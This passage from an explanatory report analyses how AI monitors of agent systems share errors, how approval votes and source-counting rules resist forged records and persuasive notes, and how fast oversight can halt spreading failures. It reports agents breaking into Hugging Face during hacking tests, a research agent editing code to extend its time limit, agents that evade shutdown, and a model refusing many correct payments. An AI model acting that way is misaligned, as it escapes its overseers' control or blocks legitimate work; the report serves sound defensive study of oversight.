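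$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the rate at which two monitors would both miss if their misses were independent. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard. In the example of the three monitors, $\theta$ is 1 for a tenth of the cases and 1/9 for the rest. Its average is 0.2 and its variance is 0.071, so any two monitors miss together 11.1% of the time, instead of 4%.

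If the two overseers are of different kinds, with difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the covariance of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ replaces the variance. It is smaller when they find different cases hard. If each tends to be strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if their failures were independent. Keeping overseers apart cannot achieve this if they all find the same cases hard.

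Hatton also found that versions did not fail independently, but later showed that running several can still improve reliability. Similarly, the three monitors did better than one despite their shared weakness.

### How many independent overseers is a group worth?

Averaging several estimates helps because independent errors partly cancel. If $k$ sources have errors of the same size and every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the average is as accurate as the average of

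$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent sources. This effective number equals $k$ when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. For any positive $r$, it can never exceed $1/r$, however many sources join.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18 independent forecasters. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1.30. Spiro mistakenly reports that limit, rounded to 1.3, as the value for three models. The accompanying variance formula is also wrong, since it would make correlated forecasters more accurate than independent ones.

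The correlation of 0.77 is partly due to unpredictable events. The study calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event counts as a shared error even if nobody could have foreseen it. Two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads have perfectly correlated errors even though neither has a weakness.

Tests with known right answers avoid most of this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. The first five were already worth 1.96, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total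 above about 2.6. The correlation in the example of the three monitors is 0.44, so that example is not extreme.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although an operator would need the right answers to know which judge was best. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap. Changing the weights can't produce a correct answer that none of the judges gave.

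Some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings of sentences that people disagreed about. But the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and to 2.0 on a test with fixed answers. The newest models in the panel date from 2025, so the exact numbers may differ for newer models.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* suggests treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign. Kohli found that unanimous verdicts from nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time, against an estimate of about 0.02% for independent judges. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 37% of the time, so unanimity did make an answer more credible, but much less than it would have if the judges had been independent.

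### Changing the instructions or the model

A company that wants its overseers to differ can vary their instructions, models, evidence, methods or the institution that employs them. Instructions are the easiest to vary, but changing them made almost no difference in Kohli's tests. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the possible answers and making the models' output more random all left the nine judges equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent judges. Asking them to reason before answering lowered the figure to 1.94.

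Switching models is the usual next step. To find out whether two models really differ, it isn't enough to count how often they agree, since two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a similarity measure for multiple-choice questions:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

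Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if each kept its accuracy but made mistakes independently and at random. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than expected from their accuracy.

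Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains much of this correlation, because better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a capable judge. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). An overseer with this bias will tend to approve mistakes that it would have made itself.

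The same study found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the increase.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the trend on more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. They found the same pattern among 349 models on a second leaderboard, but Goel and colleagues also got their data there, so this result is not independent confirmation. The 71-model leaderboard and a further test, in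 which 20 models rated job applicants, are better support.

Neither study shows why the trend occurs. Stronger models may share blind spots, or more of the questions they still get wrong may have a faulty answer key or one very tempting wrong option. There is slight later evidence from Kohli's panel that the trend continues. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93, which implies that the average correlation rose from 0.39 to about 0.44.

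Even where switching developers does make errors less correlated, it may barely reduce the number of failures that get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two overseers both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, the joint rate is

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

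They tested pairs of probes, which read a model's internal activity, on 15 open-weight models. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs (8.9%, against 9.8%). With another type, the share was slightly higher for mixed pairs (8.9%, against 8.4%), partly because two families each contributed only one, weaker model, which could appear only in mixed pairs. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

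The formula shows why improving accuracy often helps more than reducing correlation. Two monitors that each miss 20% of failures, with a correlation of 0.36, together miss 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving each monitor so that it misses 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Jha (2026) argues in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* that low correlation can also be a bad sign, since weak monitors may disagree because they make more errors rather than because they see more.

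### Changing the evidence

The forged invoice got past the payment system's checker because the shared table already held the thief's account number. A checker that reads the company's own supplier register could have stopped the theft, but a better model in the same role, or five more checkers from different developers, would not have.

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this idea on a simulated version of the same task. The study used twelve monitors, pairing each of four small models from different developers with one of three records: the supplier's invoice, the company's record of the supplier or the supplier's website. Every monitor also read the paying agent's note justifying the payment. Some attacks were meant to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to get a correct payment refused. After a pilot study, Zanolini fixed the hypotheses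 and then tested them on 6,560 new cases.

Monitors approved fraudulent payments only when they had read a record that an attacker had tampered with. In 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases, all the monitors that wrongly approved the payment had read the same record. The experiment partly guarantees this, because a monitor cannot be misled by an invoice it never receives. But all twelve monitors read the agent's note, so persuasive text there could have fooled them all into approving a fraud, and it almost never did.

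Wrong refusals spread much further. Notes urging the monitors not to pay worked on several models at once, whichever record they read, and the strongest attacks made eight to ten of the twelve monitors refuse correct payments. Across all the attacks, monitors that read the same record tended to fail together (a rank correlation of 0.70), while sharing a model family had almost no correlation with failing together (0.01).

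These patterns explain why counting votes works badly here. Four monitors read each record, so one forged record can produce four wrong approvals, and a safe vote must require at least five approvals. But if a note turns eight monitors against a correct payment, only four are left to approve it, and the vote blocks the payment. The four monitors fooled by the forged record had all read the same source, while the four that resisted the note had usually read at least two sources.

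Zanolini therefore proposes a rule that counts sources. It approves a payment if the monitors in favour have read at least two different records. This rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counts votes, and both rules approved 0.1% of frauds. A simple majority blocked 57% of correct payments. Most of the test cases were attacks, so a company should not expect these rates in ordinary use.

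The two-source rule failed the worst-case test. One note persuaded ten of the twelve monitors to refuse a correct payment, and the two that still approved it had both read the invoice. A forged invoice could lead the same two monitors to approve a fraud. Any rule that depends on who approves must treat the two payments alike, although one is correct and the other is not. In general, a rule that never approves a fraud and never blocks a correct payment can exist only if

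$$A \cup R \neq M$$

for every set $A$ of monitors that an attack can trick into approving a fraud and every set $R$ that an attack can trick into refusing a correct payment, where $M$ is the set of all monitors. If $A$ and $R$ together include everyone, the monitors that survive the second attack all belong to the group that falls for the first.

Adding one monitor of a different kind fixed this for the attacks in the study. It was an ordinary program that compared the payment with the company's supplier record, and notes could not affect its decision. When the damaging note led the ten models to reject a correct payment, the program still approved it, which gave the two remaining monitors the second source they needed. With thirteen monitors, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

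The stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, ignored the notes in all but one case. With Opus and Astra, a vote of two out of three did as well as counting sources. But a falsified record still fooled all three models, just as it fooled the small ones. Opus also refused 30% of correct payments when an invoice email contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, while the other models tested refused none. A rule that requires approval from the reader of every record would have blocked those payments, but a two-source rule lets the other readers approve them.

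The study's main limitation is that its three records were independent by design. If a clerk updates the supplier register from emailed invoices, the register and the invoice count as one source, and a forged email corrupts both. An attacker who can alter two independent records also defeats the rule. The study also covers only one made-up task, in which every fact can be looked up. Decisions that depend on judgement, such as whether a change to a program is wise, may have no second record to consult.

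### Changing the method or the institution

A fixed rule, a language model and a person tend to fail for different reasons. Persuasive text can't change the result of a rule's comparison, but a rule can't assess a contract clause or a message, which have no fields to compare. Zanolini acknowledges that three fixed rules on three well-structured records could have handled the payment task without any models. Models are useful when a record is free text or when someone has to judge whether an action makes sense.

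People may share fewer errors with one another than models do. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three language tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison is biased towards people, because the majority of the same group of people defined the right answers. A human reviewer is also less independent of the models if they receive only the table that the models have already checked.

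Changing the method overseers use can make them more accurate without making their errors less correlated. Gorbett and colleagues compared overseers that used models' written verdicts with overseers that used probes, after adjusting both to accept claims equally often. The probes reduced the share of false claims that both overseers accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of this reduction came from better accuracy, and the correlation between errors was no lower (0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written verdicts).

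A second institution may have different incentives, since an outside auditor has less reason to overlook a costly problem. But if it runs the same model on the same logs, it will probably miss the same problems as the first.

### When does a new monitor add anything?

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a precise test for whether several different overseers catch more than one. A monitor sorts all possible cases into groups whose members it can't tell apart, and this sorting is called a partition. The monitor has to treat all the cases in a group alike.

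Take three cases in the payment system. In case *a*, everything is correct. In case *b*, the invoice is genuine but the draft has the wrong amount. In case *c*, the invoice is forged, and the draft matches the table. The existing checker compares the draft with the table, so it can pick out *b* but can't tell *a* from *c*. Its partition is

$$\Pi_1 = \{\{a, c\}, \{b\}\}.$$

A second checker that makes the same comparison with a different model has the same partition. A program that compares the account number with the supplier register can pick out *c*, but it can't tell *a* from *b*, because the account is right in both:

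$$\Pi_2 = \{\{a, b\}, \{c\}\}.$$

A group of monitors can tell two cases apart if at least one member can. The resulting partition is called the join. Here it is

$$\Pi_1 \vee \Pi_2 = \{\{a\}, \{b\}, \{c\}\},$$

so the checker and the register program can together distinguish all three cases. Mahran's join criterion states that a new monitor increases what a group can distinguish only if it separates at least one pair of cases that every existing member confuses. The register program meets this test even though it would miss every wrong amount. The second table checker does not, however accurate it is.

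The criterion is about which cases a group can tell apart, but a monitor that can tell two cases apart may still reach the wrong verdict. It may see the right amount and misjudge whether the difference matters. A second model with the same information could correct that mistake, so duplicate checkers can still be worth having. They can't catch the forged invoice, because everything they read is the same in *a* and *c*.

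Mahran applies the same reasoning to an agent that can falsify one of the records its overseers use, such as its own report of what it did. If the overseers compare that record with the others, the agent can hide only what none of the other records reveals. It can invent a reason for paying early, but it can't safely claim to have paid the registered account when the bank's statement shows another one. This protection fails if the overseers never compare the records, or if the agent can alter the bank statement too.

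### Choosing another overseer and measuring joint misses

A monitor's overall detection rate is a poor guide to how many failures it will catch that the current monitor misses. Suppose the current monitor misses 20 of 100 known failures. One candidate catches 80 of the 100 but only 2 of those 20. Another catches only 40, but these include 12 of the 20. The second is the better addition, provided that its false alarms are manageable.

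A new overseer is most likely to help when it reads a record that the agents and the other overseers do not control, or when its method fails for different reasons. It is likely to add little but cost when it is the same model with different instructions, or another model with the same evidence and similar accuracy. If the existing monitors are weak, the money may be better spent improving one of them. If the company acts on any single alarm, a poor extra monitor can waste people's time but can't hide a failure that another monitor caught. In a majority vote, it can help outvote the monitor that caught the failure. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

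When every monitor misses a failure, there is no alarm, so the company will not find that failure in its alarm logs. Suppose the payment system again handles 10,000 batches of invoices a month, of which 100 go wrong, and uses the three monitors with the shared weakness. If it acts on any single alarm, about 10 failures still get through, among roughly 8,500 batches that no monitor flagged. A person who checked 500 of those batches at random would find fewer than one failure on average.

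A more efficient test is to run all the monitors on the same known failures and count the ones they all miss. With 100 known failures, about one should get past every monitor if their misses are independent, and about ten if they share the weakness, so even a set this small can usually tell the two apart. Showing that the joint miss rate is low takes more cases. If at least one monitor catches each of 375 failures, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.8%, as long as those failures resemble the ones it will face.

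The count has to cover failures that every monitor in the group misses, because results for pairs are not enough. With the shared weakness, 11.1% of failures get past both monitors in each pair, but the share that gets past all three could be anywhere from 2.2% to 11.1%.

The known failures should include natural mistakes as well as planted ones, because planted ones are often easier to spot. Deliberate attacks need a separate test. In Zanolini's study, how often two monitors made the same mistake on ordinary payments did not help predict whether they would fail together under attack (rank correlation −0.11). The study used only 80 ordinary payments, so this is weak evidence about ordinary mistakes, but it is a good reason not to rely on them to predict shared failures under attack.

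Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that works without knowing the right answers. The company asks each monitor to judge two opposite claims separately, such as "the account matches the register" and "the account does not match the register". Exactly one must be true, so if two monitors both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of cases in which this happens is a minimum for how often they accept the same false claim. If two monitors accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 cases, and in 6 of those they also both accept its opposite, the check finds those 6 and misses the other 4.

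The check misses the other 4 because the monitors gave consistent answers that were wrong. When researchers tested it on models' written verdicts, it found between 30% and 78% of the joint errors, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. For probes trained to answer opposite claims consistently, the figure was as low as 5% on one dataset. A high score on this check proves that the monitors share errors, but they may not be independent even if they score zero.

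To find more of the hidden cases, a company can have reviewers check the approved items that look riskiest. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that two overseers had both accepted. Between 31% and 48% of the claims in its top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. The detector was much less accurate on kinds of questions it had not seen in training, with an AUROC of about 0.65. On the original questions, it ranked claims less well than the combined scores of two probes, one for each model, that were trained only to recognise true claims. The best way to find two weak overseers' shared mistakes may therefore be to have a stronger one check a sample of their approvals.

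## Can oversight act before a fast failure has spread?

A monitor that catches every failure is of little use if the company acts on its alarms too late. People can probably stop a failure that spreads from agent to agent over several hours if they already have permission to stop the agents. But they can almost never stop a payment that leaves the bank within a second of the agent's decision, so the company has to prevent that kind of damage.

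### Adding up the delay

The time between the start of a failure and the moment it stops has four parts:

$$T = T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{interpretation}} + T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{effect}}.$$

In the payment system, detection ends when a monitor raises an alarm about a draft payment. Interpretation ends when the finance manager understands that the account number came from a forged invoice. The decision ends when the manager orders a halt, and the halt takes effect when the agents can no longer release payments.

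Suppose the number of affected agents doubles every 40 minutes. In *T* minutes it grows by a factor of $2^{T/40}$. The number grows 1.7-fold if the response takes 30 minutes, and eightfold if it takes two hours. A day contains 36 doublings, enough to turn one affected agent into almost 69 billion, so a failure left alone for a day would reach every agent it can. The 40-minute figure is invented but not extreme. In July 2026, the message board on OpenAI's systems went from one agent to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes if the growth was steady.

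In this example, a minute saved in any of the four parts helps equally, so it makes sense to shorten the longest part first. A faster off switch would have made little difference at OpenAI in June or July. In June, staff had an accurate alarm but decided to let the run continue, and in July the alert that led them to act came eight days after the break-in.

### How well can people keep up?

Interpretation alone can take half an hour. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents. The agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need 30 minutes to read them, without checking anything.

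Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly's data to represent the whole group, and its answer passed because that fly happened to be close to the average. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

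They had a quicker check for another task. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a glance at a simple plot of the two front legs shows whether the analysis has gone badly wrong. A glance would not reveal a smaller error, such as labels shifted by one video frame.

From cases like these, Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to know what a system can do, see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. They find that builders tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, but not the knowledge and visibility people need to use them. They recommend showing a few well-chosen warning signs instead of everything an agent does. They also want organisations to decide in advance who can halt a process or revoke an agent's credentials, and to give those people time and training. Their fieldwork covers one laboratory, where researchers examined most runs after the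 runs had finished. It is therefore stronger evidence about how slow review is than about how people respond in an emergency.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on decades of automation research to argue that overseeing agents also wears down the abilities the work requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, a problem called approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. People who rarely do a task themselves gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it, yet they have to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle. Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation in 1983.

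Training could make the problem worse. If a developer counts every approval as a success, approvals from tired reviewers will reward models for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, studies of chatbot users and programmers' accounts of their own work. That evidence makes the decline plausible but doesn't show how quickly it happens to people who oversee groups of agents. The two publications also share an author, so they are not fully independent.

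Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' work and giving reviewers a break or another task when they miss one. They also recommend having reviewers work in shifts and practise the underlying task without AI, and not letting anyone who benefits from an approval do the reviewing. Reviewers should have to explicitly verify a consequential action before it is taken, and in some cases record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

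Several of these measures deliberately slow people down. This helps when someone is deciding whether to approve an irreversible action, but is harmful when someone has to stop a spreading failure. A company can keep the benefit and avoid the harm by making approval demanding and pausing easy.

A fast response also depends on someone being available. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists, among other changes, an alerting system that pages someone within minutes of a serious alarm on any day of the week.

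### What automatic measures interrupt

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows, isolates or stops agents when a measurement crosses a set limit. It takes effect without waiting for a human decision, but each type interrupts only part of a failure.

| Measure | What it interrupts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Rapid actions or messages | The same failure at a lower speed |
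| Spending limit | Runs that use too much money or computing | Harmful actions that cost little |
| Approval before irreversible actions | The final step, such as a payment | Errors spreading before that step |
| Quarantine | Everything one agent sends to the others | Errors the others have already adopted |
| Cutting links | Spread between groups of agents | Spread within a group or through an unknown link |
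| Full shutdown | Every agent's next step | Commands already sent to outside systems |

A rate limit mainly gives people more time to respond. If halving the number of messages lengthened a failure's doubling time from 40 minutes to 80, the failure would grow 1.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold in the hour it takes people to respond. A limit on each agent may not be enough, because many agents can each stay within their limit and still do a lot of damage together.

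Requiring approval is most useful when stopping the agents later would not help. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes stronger controls where the stakes are high, the agent has many tools and the action is hard to undo. Its examples of irreversible actions are transferring money, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages. In the payment system, this suggests requiring approval before the orchestrator releases the money. The other agents can fill in a table and draft payments without approval because the company can still correct both.

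### Stopping one agent can break the others

Suppose a monitor quarantines the invoice worker halfway through a batch of 100 invoices, leaving only 50 entries in the shared table. Nothing in the table shows that the rest are missing, so the payment worker drafts payments for those 50, and the checker confirms that every draft matches the table. The other 50 invoices go unpaid, and no agent reports an error.

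The orchestrator might instead detect the gap and start a new invoice worker. If the new worker begins again at the first invoice, the company may pay 50 suppliers twice.

The company can avoid both outcomes by holding the release of payments before stopping the invoice worker. The table should also show whether each batch is complete, and the payment worker should wait until it is. Giving each invoice a unique number that the bank software will accept only once prevents double payments. Switching off each agent in turn during testing, as Reid and colleagues recommend, would reveal such dependencies before an emergency.

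### Corrections that arrive late

Late corrections can cause new errors. Suppose the company pays 7,400 euros on a bill for 1,400. The payment worker notices and gets a 6,000-euro refund from the supplier. The checker, still working from the old records, then deducts 6,000 euros from the supplier's next payment. Either correction alone would have been right, but together they leave the supplier 6,000 euros short.

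Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed a mathematical model of this problem. Each agent holds a number, such as an estimate of a cost, and its error is the difference between that number and the truth. In every round, the agents move towards their neighbours' numbers, while a verifier pushes them towards the truth. The verifier's information is $\delta$ rounds old:

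$$e_{t+1} - e_t = \eta\,\bigl(g - L_g e_t - \kappa e_{t-\delta}\bigr).$$

Here $e_t$ lists the agents' errors in round *t*, so the left side is the change in those errors over one round. The matrix $L_g$ describes how strongly neighbouring agents influence one another. These neighbours include correctors, which are agents that always hold the right answer. The step size is $\eta$, the strength of verification is $\kappa$, and $g$ is a constant push from faulty agents. The product $\beta = \eta\kappa$ is the dose, the share of the old error that the verifier tries to remove in each round.

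If the agents see one another's current numbers and adjust to them in small enough steps, the system is stable whenever the dose is below

$$\beta_c = 2\sin\frac{\pi}{4\delta + 2}.$$

This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two rounds and 0.285 for five, so a slower verifier has to correct more gently. Stability here means that the errors settle, but they can settle at a nonzero level if faulty agents keep introducing errors.

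A verifier that is two rounds behind can go on correcting an error that the agent no longer has. In an example with one agent, no neighbours and an error that has stood at 100 for several rounds, a dose of 0.3 makes the error overshoot to −26 and then fade away. A dose of 0.8 takes it to 20, −60, −140 and −156, then back up to 215, and the swings keep growing.

Itkin also studied where to place a limited number of correctors. The proposed rule adds them one at a time, each where it most reduces a measure of how far disturbances can push the agents from the truth. This achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. In an example with three groups of five agents, eight correctors placed by the rule cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement cut it to 2.5, and placing correctors on the best-connected agents cut it to 2.9. The rule has not been tried with language models, and a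 company that used it would still have to check separately that its system is stable.

The experiments give the stability result only limited support. In one experiment, a program calculated the delayed corrections and told agents running on six models to follow them, with a dose of 0.5. With a delay of five rounds, the estimates swung to both sides of the truth in at least 96% of runs for five models and in 58% for the sixth. Without a delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs. But the program imposed the same correction rule that the stability result assumes, so the experiment mainly shows that agents will pass on bad corrections if told to.

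A second experiment used 400 factual questions and a language model as the verifier, which is closer to ordinary practice. It did not establish whether delay made the errors more variable, largely because the agents often declined to answer. The June version of the paper was titled *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, and Itkin weakened its claims in the September revision. Checking the current state before applying an old correction is still sensible. When the information may be out of date, a pause is safer than a strong correction because people can lift the pause.

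### What stock markets learned from trading halts

Stock exchanges have decades of experience with circuit breakers. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. The halt gives traders time to gather information. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell while they still can, which pushes prices towards the limit faster, a pattern economists call the magnet effect.

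China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, the market reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening and the second within about two minutes of resuming. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which such a rule makes prices more volatile near the limit and makes the market more likely to reach it.

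Investors in China were also reacting to bad economic news, so the episode does not prove that the rule caused the selling. The American rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and an industry review concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. The Chinese limits were much closer together, so trading had little room to settle after the first halt.

AI agents can react to a limit, though they may not rush as frightened investors do. Passi and Singh describe a scientific research agent, built by the company Sakana AI, that ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A circuit breaker therefore has to run where the agents can't change it. Slowing agents gradually as they approach a limit may also be safer than stopping them suddenly, because it gives them less reason to hurry, but this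 is inferred from markets and hasn't been tested.

### OpenAI's pause rule

In August 2026, OpenAI made pausing the default response to its most severe alerts. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these alerts concern likely violations of a critical security boundary. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity. The safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

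The rule makes it harder for staff to let a run continue after a serious alarm, as they did in June. People still have to carry out the rule, and OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

Automated reviewers now do much of the interpretation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response, from probes of a model's internal activity to an automated investigation. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

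In November, OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out a stop. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor sends the system the identifier of a job that has to stop, and the software running the model rejects the job's next request for output. Monitors can also pause a job directly, without waiting for a person. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

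Refusing to give an agent the model's output is an effective way to stop it, because the agent needs the model for every new step. However, this doesn't cancel commands the agent has already sent. A group of agents working at the average rate of the group that solved Navier–Stokes would send about 300 more messages in 35 seconds.

If both 30-minute periods run to their limit and the stop takes another 35 seconds, the number of affected agents in the 40-minute example grows 2.9-fold. Almost all of that growth happens before anyone decides to stop. The 2.9-fold estimate also leaves out the time before the monitoring system detects the activity, which can be the longest delay.

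### False stops and late stops

A company that stops its agents at every alarm will stop a lot of good work. The monitor in the earlier example raised 79 correct alarms and 495 false ones in a month, so about 14% of its alarms were correct. If staff spent 30 minutes on each alarm, they would need 287 hours, nearly two people's full working time for the month.

How strong the evidence should be depends on what the stop costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is correct, $C_F$ the cost of an unnecessary stop and $C_L$ the loss that a necessary stop prevents. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

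$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_L}.$$

Suppose a wrong payment loses 2,000 euros. If needlessly holding one draft for a day costs 20 euros, the company should hold it whenever the chance of a real problem is above 1%, so an alarm with a 14% chance of being right is enough. If needlessly shutting down the whole system costs 1,000 euros, the chance has to be above 33%, and one such alarm doesn't justify it. But if the failure could spoil ten payments while staff investigate, the potential loss is 20,000 euros and the threshold falls to about 5%, so the company should shut the system down before investigating.

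In Elina's tests of automatic halts, early stops that caught real errors prevented damage and saved money. Among runs that finished or stopped for a real error, the cost of model calls fell by 17% to 53% in four of the six workflows. But the value of halting varied greatly with the quality of the rules. All five halts in a workflow for mapping a company's processes could be traced to a verified error, while 16 of the 22 halts in the hospital workflow could not.

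Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who run it. Staff who have lifted dozens of unnecessary pauses are more likely to lift the next one without looking, so false stops lead to late ones. Reserving full pauses for the most severe alerts, as OpenAI does, reduces this risk. OpenAI also deliberately accepts one kind of false stop, which occurs when Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. The software then refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until it is working again.

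Stopping late can also lead to a very long pause. Stopping the hacking tests in June would have interrupted only one evaluation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

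## Who oversees agents that belong to different organisations?

When OpenAI paused its training runs, it was stopping its own agents on its own computers. A company whose agent deals with a supplier's agent can't stop the supplier's agent in the same way. It usually can't read the supplier's logs either, so it may notice that something has gone wrong but be unable to find out why.

### Three tiers

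In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations govern their own agents but accept common rules, which they may have negotiated or a marketplace may have set. In an open environment, agents interact with unfamiliar agents and there is no common authority.

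| | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the logs | The organisation can read all of them | Each participant reads its own and whatever the rules require others to share | Each organisation reads its own |
| Who can stop an agent | The organisation can stop any agent | Each participant can stop its own, and a platform can suspend agents that use it | Each organisation can stop its own, and nobody can stop them all |
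| Typical failures | Misread handoffs, spreading errors, false consensus, leaks between users | Conflicting meanings, deceptive bargaining, price collusion, unapproved deals | Fake identities, poisoned public tools, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown |
| Main controls | Fixed message formats, checks of the final result, shutdown of subagents along with their parent | Agreed definitions, joint testing, cooling-off periods, monitoring of the whole group | Distrust of every counterparty, narrow permissions, voluntary identity standards |

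The failures accumulate across tiers, so agents in an open environment can also misread handoffs and reach false consensus. An organisation here means any unit with its own authority, so two departments with the same owner can belong in the federated tier if they set separate rules for their agents.

A company can also be wrong about its tier. A customer-service system built for people enters the open tier when a customer sends an AI agent instead. In July 2026, OpenAI ran hacking tests that were meant to stay under singular governance, but the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face could see the actions but not whose agents took them. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but was slow to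 connect it to the break-in. Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure a broken attribution chain.

### One misread offer in each tier

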